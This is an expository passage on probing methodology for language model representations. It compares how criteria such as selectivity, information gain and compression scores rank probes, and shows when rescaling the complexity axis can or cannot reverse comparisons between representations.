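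To test the agreement, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes for parts of speech on a multilingual BERT, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They ranked the settings by each criterion and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Criteria compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (accuracy) and information gain (cross-entropy) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
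| Selectivity in accuracy and in cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Information gain in accuracy and in cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

All nine correlations are low. A value of 0.16 means that one ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. Zhu and Rudzicz write that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in the first row are as high as those in the other two, which they consider strong baselines. But in those baselines, even switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the rank of most settings.

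The two criteria did lead to similar rules of thumb. Under both, probes were worse when training stopped before 24,000 steps, a small amount of weight decay helped, and a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units was better than none. This is probably because the criteria agree on large differences, such as the effect of far too little training, and only rank the thousands of nearly equal settings almost arbitrarily.

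### Recent models

Direct comparisons of complexity measures on recent language models are rare, but some studies report enough to show the same kind of disagreement. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) predicted seven properties of questions, such as length and parse tree depth. Probes on Glot500-m, a multilingual language model, had the lowest error on three properties, fine-tuned models on another three, and ridge regression (a linear model with weight decay) on one. Yet methods based on TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight, had the highest selectivity on four of the seven. On at least three properties, therefore, the method with the lowest error was not the most selective. As with ELMo, a method may score well on selectivity because it fits random targets poorly.

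*What are They Thinking?* (2026) tests how probe accuracy changes with probe size in seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It also trains probes on random labels and on random embeddings, the two kinds of control that Zhu and Rudzicz compared, and shows the control results layer by layer. Reporting the controls separately shows whether a layer's lead comes from the real task or from the control, which a single selectivity score does not show.

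Other studies rely on one measure. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code instead of accuracy, arguing that the code accounts for the probe's complexity and is easier to compare between models and properties. It reports a compression score, the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength. On one dataset, this score and the online codelength rank representations the same way, because the uniform codelength is the same for all of them. The two can give different orders across languages with different numbers of examples.

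A compression score can fail to predict probe accuracy when it isn't tied to the property being probed. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) trained small transformers on two artificial datasets. Dataset A had rich, repetitive patterns that did not affect the label, and few clues to the label. Dataset B had simpler patterns and frequent clues. Li scored each dataset mainly by how well the transformer learned to predict its next tokens, then trained an MLP probe on the frozen vectors and tested it on sequences with altered background patterns. Dataset A had the better compression score with all three random seeds, but the probe was more accurate for dataset B with two of them. The score measures how well the transformer compresses its training text, not how complex the probe is. Codelengths for a probe's own labels avoid this failure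 because they depend on the property being probed.

### When the order cannot change

Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of measure. Suppose that one representation's frontier is never below another's, and that a researcher replaces the complexity $c$ with $\varphi(c)$, where $\varphi$ is an increasing function such as a logarithm. The new axis stretches some parts of the plot and squeezes others, but at every complexity the same frontier is still on top. The difference between the two areas becomes

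$$\int \big(A_1(c) - A_2(c)\big)\,\varphi'(c)\,dc$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two frontiers. Since $\varphi'$ is never negative, the difference cannot change sign if $A_1 \ge A_2$ everywhere. This is true for any cap on complexity.

If the frontiers cross, stretching the part of the complexity axis where the other representation leads can reverse which one has the larger area under its frontier. The frontiers R1 and R2 from the previous section cross at a complexity of 0.5. With a complexity cap of 1, R1 has the larger area, 0.700 to 0.655. If we square the complexities, R2 has the larger area, 0.839 to 0.784. In practice, switching from hidden width to the number of weights can rescale the axis in a similar way. For MLPs with two equally wide hidden layers, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width once the layers are very wide.

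The function $\varphi$ also has to be the same for both representations. Multiplying all the fastText vectors by 10, for example, shrinks the nuclear norms of their probes but not those of the probes on BERT. This shifts only the fastText frontier along the complexity axis, so even a frontier that was higher everywhere can fall below the other in places. Measuring complexity with shuffled labels causes a similar problem, because the same MLP can memorise more labels with BERT's vectors than with fastText's.

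A stronger guarantee holds for measures that depend only on the probe family, such as hidden width, number of layers or the limit on rank. Suppose a researcher trains the same families on two representations, and the first is more accurate with every family. Then for each probe on the second, there is a more accurate probe on the first with the same complexity. The first representation's frontier is therefore higher under every such measure, even if the measures order the families differently. The guarantee also covers the number of weights if the two representations' vectors have the same length.

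In Voita and Titov's results, ELMo's layer 1 is more accurate than layer 2 with all ten probe settings, so no measure based on width, depth or number of weights could rank layer 2 ahead on those figures. Selectivity could still do so, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Layer 1's margins are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, though, and with a different random seed layer 2 was 0.1 points more accurate in the default setting.
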